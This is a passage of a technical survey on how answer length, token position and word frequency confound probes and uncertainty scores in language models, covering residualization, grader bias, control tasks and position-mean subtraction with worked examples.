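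Residualization lowered the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842, while token count alone reached 0.657. The paper reports intervals of about ±0.01 for the two probes, but these describe the average over 50 overlapping splits of the same tasks. A standard approximation gives about ±0.04 for a new sample of 444 tasks, which is still much smaller than either probe's lead over token count.

The drop of 0.039 is not the share of the signal that comes from length. A more useful question is how well the probe would rank a solved and a failed task of equal length. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, and the raw probe uses length as well as possible, the answer follows from *z* = Φ⁻¹(AUROC):

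*z*²(equal length) = *z*²(raw) − *z*²(length) = 1.18² − 0.40²

This gives *z* = 1.11, or an AUROC of 0.87. Residualization gives a lower number because it also removes some of the effect of correctness. Di Cicco could check the estimate directly by using only pairs of tasks with similar token counts.

A linear regression also leaves curved length effects in the hidden states, as in the earlier example of logarithmic attention entropy, and a probe could still use them. Di Cicco trained nonlinear models on token count, and none ranked the tasks better than 0.657. This limits how much the leftover effects could matter, although it does not test whether they are present. Even if the residualized probe had recovered all the length information those models used, the formula above would still give 0.82 for tasks of equal length. Replacing the line with a smooth curve would be an easy further check.

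A more serious alternative explanation is that the probe may only detect how hard a problem is. That would still be useful for predicting failure, but it would not show that the model represents anything about its own chance of success. Testing the probe separately on the easy, medium and hard tasks would help separate the two explanations. The result also comes from a single model with 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far it generalizes.

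### When the grader also depends on length

So far the labels have been trustworthy because unit tests decided whether the code worked. For free-text answers, researchers often use an automatic grader that compares the answer with a reference. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) analyze the case where both the grader's errors and the uncertainty score depend on length, which they call a mutual bias.

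Let *A* be the true AUROC, the chance that a correct answer has lower uncertainty than a wrong one. Let *a* be the share of answers graded correct that really are correct, and *b* the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. The measured AUROC compares one answer from each graded group. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score once the true label is fixed, there are three cases:

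- Both grades are right, with probability *ab*, and the comparison succeeds with probability *A*.
- Both grades are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so the pair is reversed and the comparison succeeds with probability 1 − *A*.
- One grade is wrong, so both answers belong to the same true class and the comparison is a coin toss.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = ½ + (*a* + *b* − 1)(*A* − ½)

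With *a* = *b* = 0.9, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Every score moves toward 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same as long as *a* + *b* exceeds 1.

This no longer works when the errors depend on length. Suppose half of all answers are short and half are long, and half of each group is correct. The grader's only mistake is to reject half of the correct long answers. Two thirds of the answers it accepts are then short, compared with 40% of those it rejects. An uncertainty score that simply equals answer length now gets an AUROC of 0.63, and a score that treats long answers as more certain gets 0.37, although the true value for both is 0.5.

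Common graders make this kind of mistake. ROUGE-L F1 combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer with the share of the answer that appears in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, France" scores 0.67, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29, which falls below the usual threshold of 0.5.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight kinds of uncertainty score with seven ways of grading answers, four models and four question-answering datasets. Changing the grading method changed the ranking of the scores, especially for sequence probability, perplexity and probes. Token and character counts were competitive when grading was based on word overlap or text embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Four people also graded each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them most closely.

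Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges after checking them against human grades. If the same model also produces the uncertainty score, the judge could introduce a mutual bias, which affects both the grade and the score. Token frequency could also cause mutual bias, because an answer with rare words may have higher uncertainty and share fewer words with the reference.

Probes are particularly vulnerable to grader bias because they train on the grader's labels. If the grader wrongly rejects long answers, a probe can learn to detect length and then score well on test labels with the same bias. Residualizing the hidden states on length would weaken this effect but would not correct the labels.

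A token limit can make even a strict grader's results depend on answer length. Di Cicco stopped each answer after 1,024 tokens, so a program that would have been correct could fail because it was cut off. *How Much is Left?* showed that probes can partly predict answer length from the last prompt token, so some of the 0.842 may come from predicting which programs would be cut off. Removing prompt length does not remove this information. Dropping truncated answers from the analysis would show how much truncation matters.

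*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* avoids most of the problem by accepting only exact matches with a number or an option letter. The one exception it reports is multiple-choice responses that the grader could not match to any option. The grader marked these as wrong, and they tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.475 for Gemma-3-12B on one benchmark.

The token limit may be a second exception. On the AIME mathematics problems, 11% of Olmo-3-Think-7B's responses reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. The grader found no answer in 9% of responses, and these made up nearly a third of those counted as wrong. Length will predict errors well in such a dataset partly because the longest responses never reach an answer.

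### Length-corrected uncertainty scores

The same regression works on a single uncertainty score. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fit a line to the scores of a training set and subtract it:

*û* = α*L* + β

corrected score = *u* − *û*

Here *u* is the uncertainty score and *L* is the number of tokens in the answer. This step needs no information about which answers are good.

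They first measured the effects of length in translation, summarization and grade-school arithmetic. Summed surprisal rose with answer length in every task. Mean surprisal and mean next-token entropy usually fell as answers got longer, even though dividing by length is meant to remove the effect of length. A model with high entropy at its first token, as in the earlier example, would produce the same pattern.

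Removing the whole length trend makes sense only if quality does not depend on length. In the arithmetic problems, longer answers were more often wrong. For arithmetic and summarization, Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line to the quality of graded training answers, *q̂* = δ*L* + γ, and use

corrected score = *u* − *û* − *q̂*

When quality falls with length, −*q̂* rises, so long answers again get higher uncertainty scores. The added trend now follows the observed error rate instead of how the score is calculated. The two lines have to be on comparable scales, or one will dominate the other.

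They evaluated the scores by discarding the most uncertain answers first and tracking the average quality of the rest. The prediction-rejection ratio is 0 if this works no better than discarding answers at random and 1 if it works as well as discarding the worst answers first. The table shows the average change after the correction. COMET and MetricX are automatic graders of translations.

| Uncertainty score | Translation, COMET | Translation, MetricX | Summaries | Arithmetic |
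|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed surprisal | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Mean surprisal | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean next-token entropy | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Word overlap between sampled answers | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

The scores that depend most on length generally gain the most. Some gains are large, such as a rise from 0.19 to 0.47 for summed surprisal when Llama 3.1 8B translated one Finnish–English dataset.

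But the benefit for summed surprisal is twice as large when the same translations are graded with MetricX instead of COMET. Vashurin and colleagues treat translation quality as largely independent of length, but their regressions show some significant trends. In one Russian–English dataset, COMET scores fall slightly with length, while scores from XCOMET, a related grader, rise. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from the graders' own length effects, as the mutual-bias argument predicts.

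The arithmetic results need a different caution because the second line uses graded answers to learn how strongly length predicts errors. The corrected score therefore combines an uncertainty score with a small trained length detector. This is fine for filtering answers, but it does not show that mean surprisal itself measures uncertainty better after the correction. Reporting *u* − *û* and −*q̂* separately would show where the gain comes from.

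Fitting a curve instead of a line gave mixed results. For Llama's translations in one Czech–English dataset, the ratio for summed surprisal rose from 0.47 with a line to 0.50 with a quadratic curve and 0.53 with a cubic one. For mean entropy, it fell from 0.58 with a line to 0.46 with a quadratic curve, but was 0.59 with a cubic one. A quadratic curve must change direction at some point, so it may adjust the scores of the longest answers in the wrong direction. Vashurin and colleagues warn that a line may be too simple for multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can rise and fall in phases.

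### Residualizing ranks, and signals that length hides

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* replaces both the score and the output length with their ranks before the regression. If a score depends only on length and always rises or always falls as length increases, the two sets of ranks form a straight line, however curved the original relationship is. Subtracting the regression's prediction then leaves nothing. Using ranks suits reasoning models, whose answers range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

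The method reduced the AUROC of the hedging count from 0.807 to 0.474 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.467 to 0.148 for Gemma-3-12B. Taken literally, the Gemma result would be a strong reversed signal, meaning that answers with more hedging for their length are more likely to be correct.

A more mundane explanation is that most of Gemma's answers contain no hedges, so their scores are tied before the correction. The regression then subtracts a slightly different amount from each score depending on the answer's length, which ranks the tied answers by length. AUROC depends only on order, so even a tiny slope is enough to have this effect. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model on the MATH-500 problems, with shorter answers more often correct. Ranking the tied answers in the opposite direction would give about 0.107, close to the reported 0.148. The paper does not report how many answers had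 no hedges, so this is a guess, but it is worth checking for ties when residualizing a count.

Removing length can also raise an AUROC. Suppose wrong answers average one standard deviation longer than right ones. An uncertainty score has a useful part that is also one standard deviation higher for wrong answers, but the score falls as length rises, by just enough to cancel that difference. The raw score then has an AUROC of 0.5. Residualizing it on length raises the AUROC to 0.71, an effect statisticians call suppression.

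The same study reports a probe whose AUROC rose from 0.466 to 0.510 after residualization, and interprets this as suppression. A rise is consistent with suppression, but the corrected probe is barely better than chance. The example therefore shows at most that length was pushing the score the wrong way, not that it was hiding a useful signal.

The arithmetic results of Vashurin and colleagues are a more promising case. Longer answers have lower mean surprisal but contain errors more often, so long wrong answers look too confident. Correcting for this raised the prediction-rejection ratio from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma 2 9B. But these gains include the effect of the added quality trend, so suppression may explain only part of them.

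A researcher who tests for length effects only after finding a good probe will miss suppression, where length hides a real relationship and makes a score look weak. It makes more sense to decide on the adjustment in advance and apply it to the weak scores as well.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Researchers can also divide answers into groups of similar length and calculate the AUROC within each group. Unlike fitting a line or curve, this makes no assumption about the shape of the length effect. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, which compares 46 uncertainty scores. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked every passage of a response that the supplied documents contradict or do not support.

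For Llama-2-13B, the share of responses with at least one such hallucination rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75 overall, higher than any uncertainty score for that model. Within the five length groups, its average AUROC was 0.54 to 0.57, so the grouping removed most of the length effect.

Part of the rise follows from how the label is defined. A response counts as hallucinated if it has at least one marked passage, and a longer response has more chances to contain one. If hallucinations occurred independently and at a constant rate per token, a rise from 0.27 to 0.85 would require the longest responses to be about six times as long as the shortest. The model might therefore be no less reliable per sentence in long responses. RAGTruth also mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data, which may differ in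 both length and difficulty.

The uncertainty scores showed no common pattern across length groups:

| Score | Mistral-7B | Llama-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Informative in all five groups | Near or below chance |
| Claim-conditioned probability, which considers whether alternative words would change a claim | Informative in all five groups | Near or below chance |
| Attention score, based on attention weights | No rise with length | Rose from 0.50 to 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model |

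The two probability scores had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75 for Mistral. In the longest group for Llama-2-13B, only about 59 of 392 responses were free of hallucinations, so AUROCs for that group are uncertain by roughly ±0.06. Small differences between groups mean little, but the rise from 0.50 to 0.77 is too large to dismiss as noise.

Agnimo and colleagues conclude that length does not explain the performance of all the scores. Their results also suggest that a length correction fitted on one model should not be reused for another. Even within one model, no single correction would suit the attention score, because its ability to separate good from bad responses changes with length. Subtracting a trend can shift the scores of long responses, but it cannot make an uninformative score informative for short ones.

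### When length reflects difficulty

As described earlier, controlling for length removes part of the effect of difficulty when difficulty acts through length. The same can happen when the activation responds to difficulty but not to length at all:

prompt length ← difficulty → hidden state

Suppose half the prompts are hard and half are easy, and an activation separates them with an AUROC of 0.76. Length separates them with an AUROC of 0.92 but has no effect on the activation. The two still correlate because both are higher for hard prompts. Residualizing the activation on length therefore lowers its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.63, although its AUROC among prompts of equal length is still 0.76.

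The example is realistic, since output length predicted correctness on MATH-500 with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 in all eight models that *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested. In such a dataset, a low AUROC after residualization is weak evidence that a probe detects only length. A high AUROC is stronger evidence that the probe detects something besides length, because residualization attributes all of the shared signal to length. This argument supports Di Cicco's 0.842, at least for prompt length.

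Comparing answers of equal length avoids the error in the example, where difficulty has only two levels. It doesn't solve the problem when difficulty varies continuously, because two prompts of equal length are then closer in difficulty than two random prompts.

The researcher can better estimate the direct effect of length by changing length while keeping difficulty constant. The fillers of different lengths described earlier allow this, because the slope *bⱼ* can be estimated from the differences between versions of the same prompt. Subtracting *bⱼn* from the original hidden states then removes the direct effect of length and leaves the part that comes from difficulty. The slopes are only approximate, since filler may affect a model differently from a naturally long problem. Filler could also make a problem harder for the model, which the researcher can check by testing whether the model's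 accuracy changes.

Length is useful information for someone who only wants a warning about wrong answers. One way to keep that information is to add back the trend in quality with length, as Vashurin and colleagues do. But the trend needs to come from the same kind of task. In their data, longer answers were less accurate in arithmetic and slightly better in summarization, so a trend learned from one would give the wrong warnings in the other.

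## Simple baselines and negative controls

These adjustments all depend on an estimate of how length affects an activation or a score. A negative control needs no such estimate because it repeats the analysis where the claimed content is absent. If a probe for syntax does almost as well on labels unrelated to syntax, its accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents syntax.

### Random labels for each word

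Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control task for probes that predict a word's part of speech. They gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb everywhere it occurs, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

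The table shows their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates most transformers.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Small neural network | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe is hardly more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it memorizes far more. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Probes on the language model's first layer are more accurate but less selective than probes on its second. Their higher accuracy may be only because individual words are easier to recognize in the first layer.

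Other researchers have criticized the control task itself. It always gives "love" the same random tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this makes the task trivial, since the best strategy is to memorize. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although another test had ranked it best. Hidden states identify words, so a high score on random tags may come partly from the hidden states rather than the probe's own capacity.

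*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces probe accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the hidden states. Transmitting the labels takes more bits when the probe has to memorize them, so researchers don't have to tune the probe's size for selectivity.

Neither measure controls for token frequency. Suppose the task is to tell function words from content words, and the hidden states contain only log frequency. A probe would do well on the real labels, because function words are much more common, and poorly on the random ones, which don't follow frequency, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but in this case it would reflect only frequency. A better control would shuffle the real labels among words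 of similar frequency, so that the control probe could use frequency as effectively as the real one.

### Random labels for each position

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted control tasks to token position. They had two models answer questions step by step and recorded the hidden state at every generated token. They then inserted each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly, and noted whether the answer was correct. A linear probe predicted this outcome from the inserted state.

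Earlier states produced correct answers more often than later ones, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two control probes. The first had to learn one random label for each position. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The table gives the mean AUROC over 25 tasks.

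| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The second control is more informative because it shows how well a probe can perform by using the real relationship between position and success. That relationship is usually weak, but there are exceptions that don't show up in the averages. For Llama on multistep arithmetic, the shuffled labels still gave an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the real labels.

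Shuffling labels within positions also breaks the link between the label and everything about the state except its position. The real probe may have used signs that a question was easy, since states from easy questions mostly succeed, or the presence of tokens such as digits. It may also have used how close a state was to the end of its answer, which varies among states at the same position. None of these cues could help the control probe. Comparing only successful and failed states from the same question, a few tokens apart, would rule out differences between questions and most of the position effect.

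### Classifiers without activations

A more direct baseline is a classifier that receives only length, position or frequency, such as Di Cicco's token-count baseline. When a probe makes a prediction at every token, the baseline also has to change from token to token. The number of tokens left in an answer falls by one at each step, so a probe that only tracked position could look impressive if it weren't compared with a baseline like the countdown in *How Much is Left?*.

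A probe and a baseline can have similar AUROCs while using different information. Suppose a probe and prompt length each have an AUROC of 0.66. If their values are normally distributed and independent within each class, combining them raises the AUROC to 0.72. If the probe only detects length, the combined AUROC is still 0.66. Researchers should therefore report the combined AUROC as well as the two separate ones.

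Length-only baselines also miss differences in vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studies probes for unsafe prompts and trains classifiers on the prompt text alone, using the same eight folds as the probes. One classifier uses word counts, giving more weight to words that occur in few prompts. Such a classifier can use word frequency and topic, but it may not capture length, because many implementations rescale each prompt's counts to a fixed total size. A token-count baseline is therefore still needed alongside it.

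The model's own uncertainty is often the strongest simple baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe that predicts when a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat a word-count classifier by 0.11 in AUROC, but a classifier fitted to entropy reached 0.727, 0.033 below the probe. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so it is unclear which is better. The paper recommends comparing probes with a fitted baseline on the same cases by default.

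More inputs do not guarantee a stronger baseline, however. The paper's combined model without activations reached only 0.705, less than entropy alone, one of its simplest competitors. Adding hidden states raised it to 0.772, but a gain of 0.067 over such a weak baseline is weak evidence for the value of hidden states.

### Untrained networks and shuffling

An untrained network shows which effects come from the architecture and the input. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights, and a linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Much of the accuracy evidently comes from the word's identity. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained one. Researchers who compare language models with brain recordings also use untrained networks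 as baselines.

A probe that fails on an untrained network and succeeds on a trained one may still be detecting length or token frequency. Training creates massive activations, attention sinks and the outlier dimensions that track frequency, so a comparison with an untrained network can greatly underestimate these effects.

Shuffling the labels across all prompts checks the procedure for errors. If the AUROC stays well above 0.5, something is wrong, such as information leaking from the test data into training. Shuffling does not test for confounds, because it breaks the label's link with length as well as with content, so a probe that detects only length still passes. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length preserves the link with length, as the within-position control does for position.

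Shuffling a prompt's tokens removes word order but keeps the vocabulary and the exact token count. The researcher can leave the last token in place and train a new probe on the shuffled prompts. If the AUROC hardly changes, the probe doesn't need word order, and length, frequency or topic may be enough. A large drop is harder to interpret because scrambled text is so unusual that the model may process it differently in many ways, including how it handles individual words.

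### A control probe across 32 models

Negative controls can also test conclusions about many models at once. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) examined whether models with more decodable syntax also make better grammatical judgments. They trained three kinds of probe on 32 models to recover which words in a sentence depend on which, then used each model's probe score to predict its accuracy on BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs mentioned earlier.

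A model with better hidden states in general might do well on both measures, even if its judgments don't use the syntactic information the probe finds. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe on a task without syntax. They trained it to predict the distance between two words in GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, using only pairs with the same part of speech.

None of the syntax probes predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena, they significantly predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement (words such as "himself" and "herself"), and only two of the three probes did so. The control probe also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken". Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the link with anaphor agreement is probably spurious.

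Their evidence is weaker than that. The control probe reproduced the same kind of link, but for a different phenomenon. When they added its score to the regression for anaphor agreement, the syntax probes remained significant (*p* = 0.040 and *p* = 0.005) and their slopes barely changed. So hidden-state quality, as measured by this control, does not explain the link for anaphor agreement.

The slope is also doubtful because most models scored above 93% on anaphor agreement, so small differences near the ceiling determine it. Several models come from the same family, so the effective sample size is smaller than 32. The control probe shows that a correlation of this kind can arise without syntax, but it doesn't show which of the correlations arose that way.

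### Neurons measured against their ordinary behavior

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) builds several controls into the measurement itself. The study searches the 147,456 neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code model, for those that respond to elements of Python, such as the "for" loop or the function "len".

A program generates three sets of prompts. Set A contains the element in its normal role. Set B contains the same token elsewhere, such as in a comment, string or name. Set C is ordinary code. The program draws names, nesting, length and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 Python files and logs every choice.

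If A and B have the same token at the read position, its frequency should not explain a difference between them. The match needs checking because the tokenizer treats an indented "for" and one at the start of a line as different tokens. Wilam kept only elements for which at least 80% of the prompts had the same token at the read position, which left 169 of 188.

Wilam then converts each activation *x* to

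*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation in set C at the same kind of position. There are 20 kinds, or cells. They combine four classes of token (keywords, identifiers, symbols, and newlines or indents) with the fifth of the prompt in which the token stands. A neuron's response is its average *z* over set A minus its average over set B. A response of 2 means that the neuron reacts to the element's role by two of its ordinary standard deviations more than to the token alone.

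**Repeated draws.** To measure noise, Wilam generates A and B a second time, with the same eight basic structures but new names and surroundings. Each draw gives a profile, a list with one response per neuron. The noise unit is the distance between the two profiles:

*d* = √(2(1 − cosine similarity))

The median similarity was 0.986, so a typical noise unit is about 0.17. A difference of 0.51 between two elements would equal three noise units. This unit is too small for confidence intervals because both draws share the same structures, so Wilam resamples the structures to compute the intervals.

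Repeating a draw cannot reveal a bias that both draws share. For eight compound statements, A and B differed in which other Python elements they contained. Correcting this difference for the "with" statement moved its profile by 5.5 noise units. Reweighting the prompts to a different mix of names, lengths and other properties moved the typical profile by 2.3 noise units. A profile therefore describes a neuron's response to a particular population of prompts.

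In one negative control, Wilam shuffled the A and B labels for 31 elements, and every real profile was at least seven times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. In another, which used random weights, the two draws still had a similarity of about 0.71, so only similarity well above that level is evidence of something the model learned.

Wilam tested the same 31 elements with different amounts of padding before the target. For the typical element, 2.4% of neurons were length-sensitive, but for eight elements the share exceeded 5%. The table shows these eight, first with each prompt's own cell and then with the unpadded prompt's cell.

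| Statement | Length-sensitive neurons | With the unpadded cell |
|---|---|---|
| with | 55% | 40% |
| for | 49% | 31% |
| if | 47% | 31% |
| while | 36% | 19% |
| from … import | 31% | 16% |
| assert | 21% | 14% |
| del | 10% | Below 5% |
| return | 8% | Below 5% |

Part of the sensitivity comes from dividing prompts into fifths. If "for" is token 6 of 20, it is in the second fifth. Adding 20 tokens of padding in front makes it token 26 of 40, which is in the fourth fifth, where μ and σ are different. If a neuron's activation is 1 higher in set A than in set B at both lengths, but σ is 0.5 in the second fifth and 0.8 in the fourth, padding lowers the response from 2 to 1.25. Padding moved the target to a later fifth in 54% to 98% of prompts, depending on the statement.

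Another drawback of relative position is that, in a model with a causal mask, text added after the target can't affect the target's activation but can move the target to an earlier fifth and so change *z*. Cells based on the token count from the start would avoid this. Wilam chose fifths so that every cell would contain data from prompts of 2 to 313 tokens.

Six statements remain above 5% even with the unpadded cell, so the cells explain only part of the problem. Wilam advises against comparing these statements across prompts of different lengths. Comparisons between training checkpoints don't have this problem, because every checkpoint receives the same prompts.

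Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest responses to an element its carriers. Merging cells into coarser ones changed which neurons were carriers. The new sets typically shared 73% to 87% of their neurons with the originals, depending on which cells were merged. For 78 to 167 of the 169 elements, this overlap was smaller than the overlap between carrier sets from two draws of the prompts.

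An invented example shows why. Neuron 1 varies widely at keywords, with a standard deviation of 4, but only by 0.5 elsewhere. If keywords make up 10% of tokens and its mean is the same everywhere, its overall standard deviation is 1.35. Neuron 2 has a standard deviation of 1 at every kind of position. Suppose neuron 1 responds to "for" by 3 and neuron 2 by 1.5:

| Baseline | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
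|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| All tokens | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The coarse baseline selects neuron 1, whose activation simply varies at keywords. In Wilam's data, a token's class affected the selection more than which fifth of the prompt the token appeared in.

Removing neurons does not show which baseline is better. At the end of pretraining, removing the carriers identified with the 20 cells raised the model's loss by 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons did. For the carriers identified with a single cell for all tokens, the difference was 0.73 nats. Wilam expected the larger effect, because neurons with large activations tend to matter more when removed, whether or not they are specific to the element.

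Standardization can also reverse a trend. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the raw response size fell for 148 of 169 elements, but the standardized size rose for 144 because σ shrank during training. Wilam therefore uses raw activations to compare sizes. All of these results come from one model and one programming language.

### Attention relative to its expected position profile

The same idea works for attention. Some researchers rank the tokens of a prompt by how much attention they receive, but under a causal mask early tokens are visible to more of the others. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a prompt of *N* tokens, token *j* receives an average weight of

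*a*ⱼ = (1/*N*) × (1/*j* + 1/(*j* + 1) + … + 1/*N*)

With 100 tokens, the first receives 0.052, the fiftieth 0.0071 and the last 0.0001, whatever the words are.

Ren, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *When Entropy Is Not Enough*, correct for this with a position prior π, the attention that tokens at similar positions usually receive. They estimate it from training prompts, separately for each head, range of prompt lengths and relative position, and compute

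*r*ⱼ = log *a*ⱼ − α log π

With α = 1, the value used in the paper, the corrected score is the log of the ratio of actual to expected attention. A token that receives twice the attention expected for its position scores log 2, whatever that position is. The correction reduced the scores' average correlation with the profile expected under the causal mask from 0.54 to 0.09.

Ren and colleagues use the scores to weight hidden states when predicting how long an answer will be. Without the correction, the average error for Qwen2.5-3B rose from 95.9 to 104.3 tokens. They also asked three people to rate the importance of tokens in 240 prompts. The raters considered 68% of the tokens in the top 30% by corrected score important. The reported precision and recall imply that they considered about 44% of all tokens important, so the scores do better than chance. Evaluating the tokens with the highest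 uncorrected scores in the same way would show how much the correction contributes.

A prior estimated from real prompts can remove more than position effects. If most prompts end with the actual question, the last tokens may receive extra attention because they matter, and dividing by the prior would remove that attention too. A prior from the even-attention formula would keep it, but would also keep the attention sink at the first token.

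### Balancing a probe for training order

In some experiments, researchers can hold position and frequency constant from the start and then test subtler explanations. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether they could tell from a model's activations when it had learned something. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts in sequence, each about different famous people renamed with random aliases. A probe distinguished names from the first and last sets with more than 90% accuracy, even for names it had not been trained on.

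Every alias in an experiment had the same number of tokens, and every test question used the same template, so position and length were constant. The model had also seen each alias equally often. The probe's accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled its labels, and also when they used a model without this training, which rules out differences between the aliases themselves. Accuracy was also 50% when the model had learned all six sets mixed together, so the signal depends on the order of training.

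The probe could still have relied on something simple, such as larger activations for recent names. In a version with two training stages, the last token's hidden state had an average norm of 15.4 for early names and 16.1 for late ones, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. By the formula from the first section, norm alone would give an AUROC of about 0.67.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced the probe's training data on six activation statistics at once: the norm, the maximum, the mean, the standard deviation, and two measures of the distribution's shape. They divided each statistic into bins and kept equal numbers of early and late names in every combination of bins. They did the same for seven statistics of the model's output scores, including next-token entropy. To separate the effect of balancing from that of having less data, they also trained probes on random subsets of the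 same size.

Balancing lowered the probe's accuracy more than random removal did at only two or three of the last ten token positions. At one position where the average norms were identical, the probe still reached about 70% accuracy. Simple differences in size or confidence therefore explain little of the result.

The balancing was less strict than it sounds. Fifteen bins for each of six statistics give 11.4 million combinations for about 12,800 training examples, so most names have no counterpart and drop out. Wider bins keep more names but allow larger differences within each bin. The researchers also balanced only the training data. The test names still differed in norm, so a probe whose direction happened to correlate with norm could benefit from that difference. Balancing the test names as well would prevent this.

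Frequency may be harder to separate from recency outside this experiment. When the model trained on one set for 15 passes instead of 5, the average activation for that set moved further in the "recent" direction. In ordinary training data, some names occur thousands of times more often than others, so a probe may classify a name as recent only because it is common.

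## Interventions that remove position, length or frequency information

A program can change any number in a language model's hidden state, so researchers can remove information about a word's position and let the model carry on. Eye-tracking and ERP researchers can estimate the effect of position, but they can't remove that information from a reader's brain while the person reads. Changing recorded activations before training a probe tests what the probe can read. To test what the model uses, researchers change a hidden state while the model runs, so that the later layers continue from the new values.

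### Subtracting position means

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the hidden state at position *t* of text *c* into four parts:

*h* = μ + pos*ₜ* + ctx*_c* + remainder

Here μ is the mean hidden state over all texts and positions. The position part, pos*ₜ*, is the mean over all texts at position *t*, minus μ. The context part, ctx*_c*, is the mean over all positions of text *c*, minus μ. Subtracting pos*ₜ* from each hidden state at position *t* removes the average effect of position.

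The table shows invented values of one hidden-state entry in two texts. In both, μ is 5 and the position parts are +3, 0 and −3.

| Case | Text | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | After subtracting pos*ₜ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Additive | B | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Not additive | A | 10 | 6 | 2 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Not additive | B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 |

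In the additive case, position affects both texts equally, so the subtraction leaves only the difference between them. In the other case, the entry falls by 8 in text A and by 4 in text B. After the subtraction, it still falls in A but rises in B. Additivity fails whenever the effect of position depends on the content. Song and Zhong did not study the remainder closely, but they describe it as "not negligible" and found that it contains information about individual tokens.

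The position part is much larger in some models than in others. On a scale from 0 to 1, its strength relative to all variation around μ averaged 0.84 in GPT-2, 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2 on the same kind of web text. In GPT-2 it occupied about 11 of 768 dimensions, so no single direction contains all of it.

For a linear probe with weights *w*, the average position effect adds *w*·(pos₅₅₇ − pos₅₀₀) to the score of a 557-token prompt compared with a 500-token one. If failed prompts average 557 tokens and solved ones 500, comparing this number with the actual gap in scores shows roughly how much of the gap comes from average position.

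The position means should come from a separate set of texts that all have the same length. If they come from the prompts being studied, only long prompts contribute to the mean at position 600. If most long prompts are failures, that mean includes whatever failed prompts have in common, so subtracting it removes part of the signal the probe is supposed to find.

### Linear concept erasure

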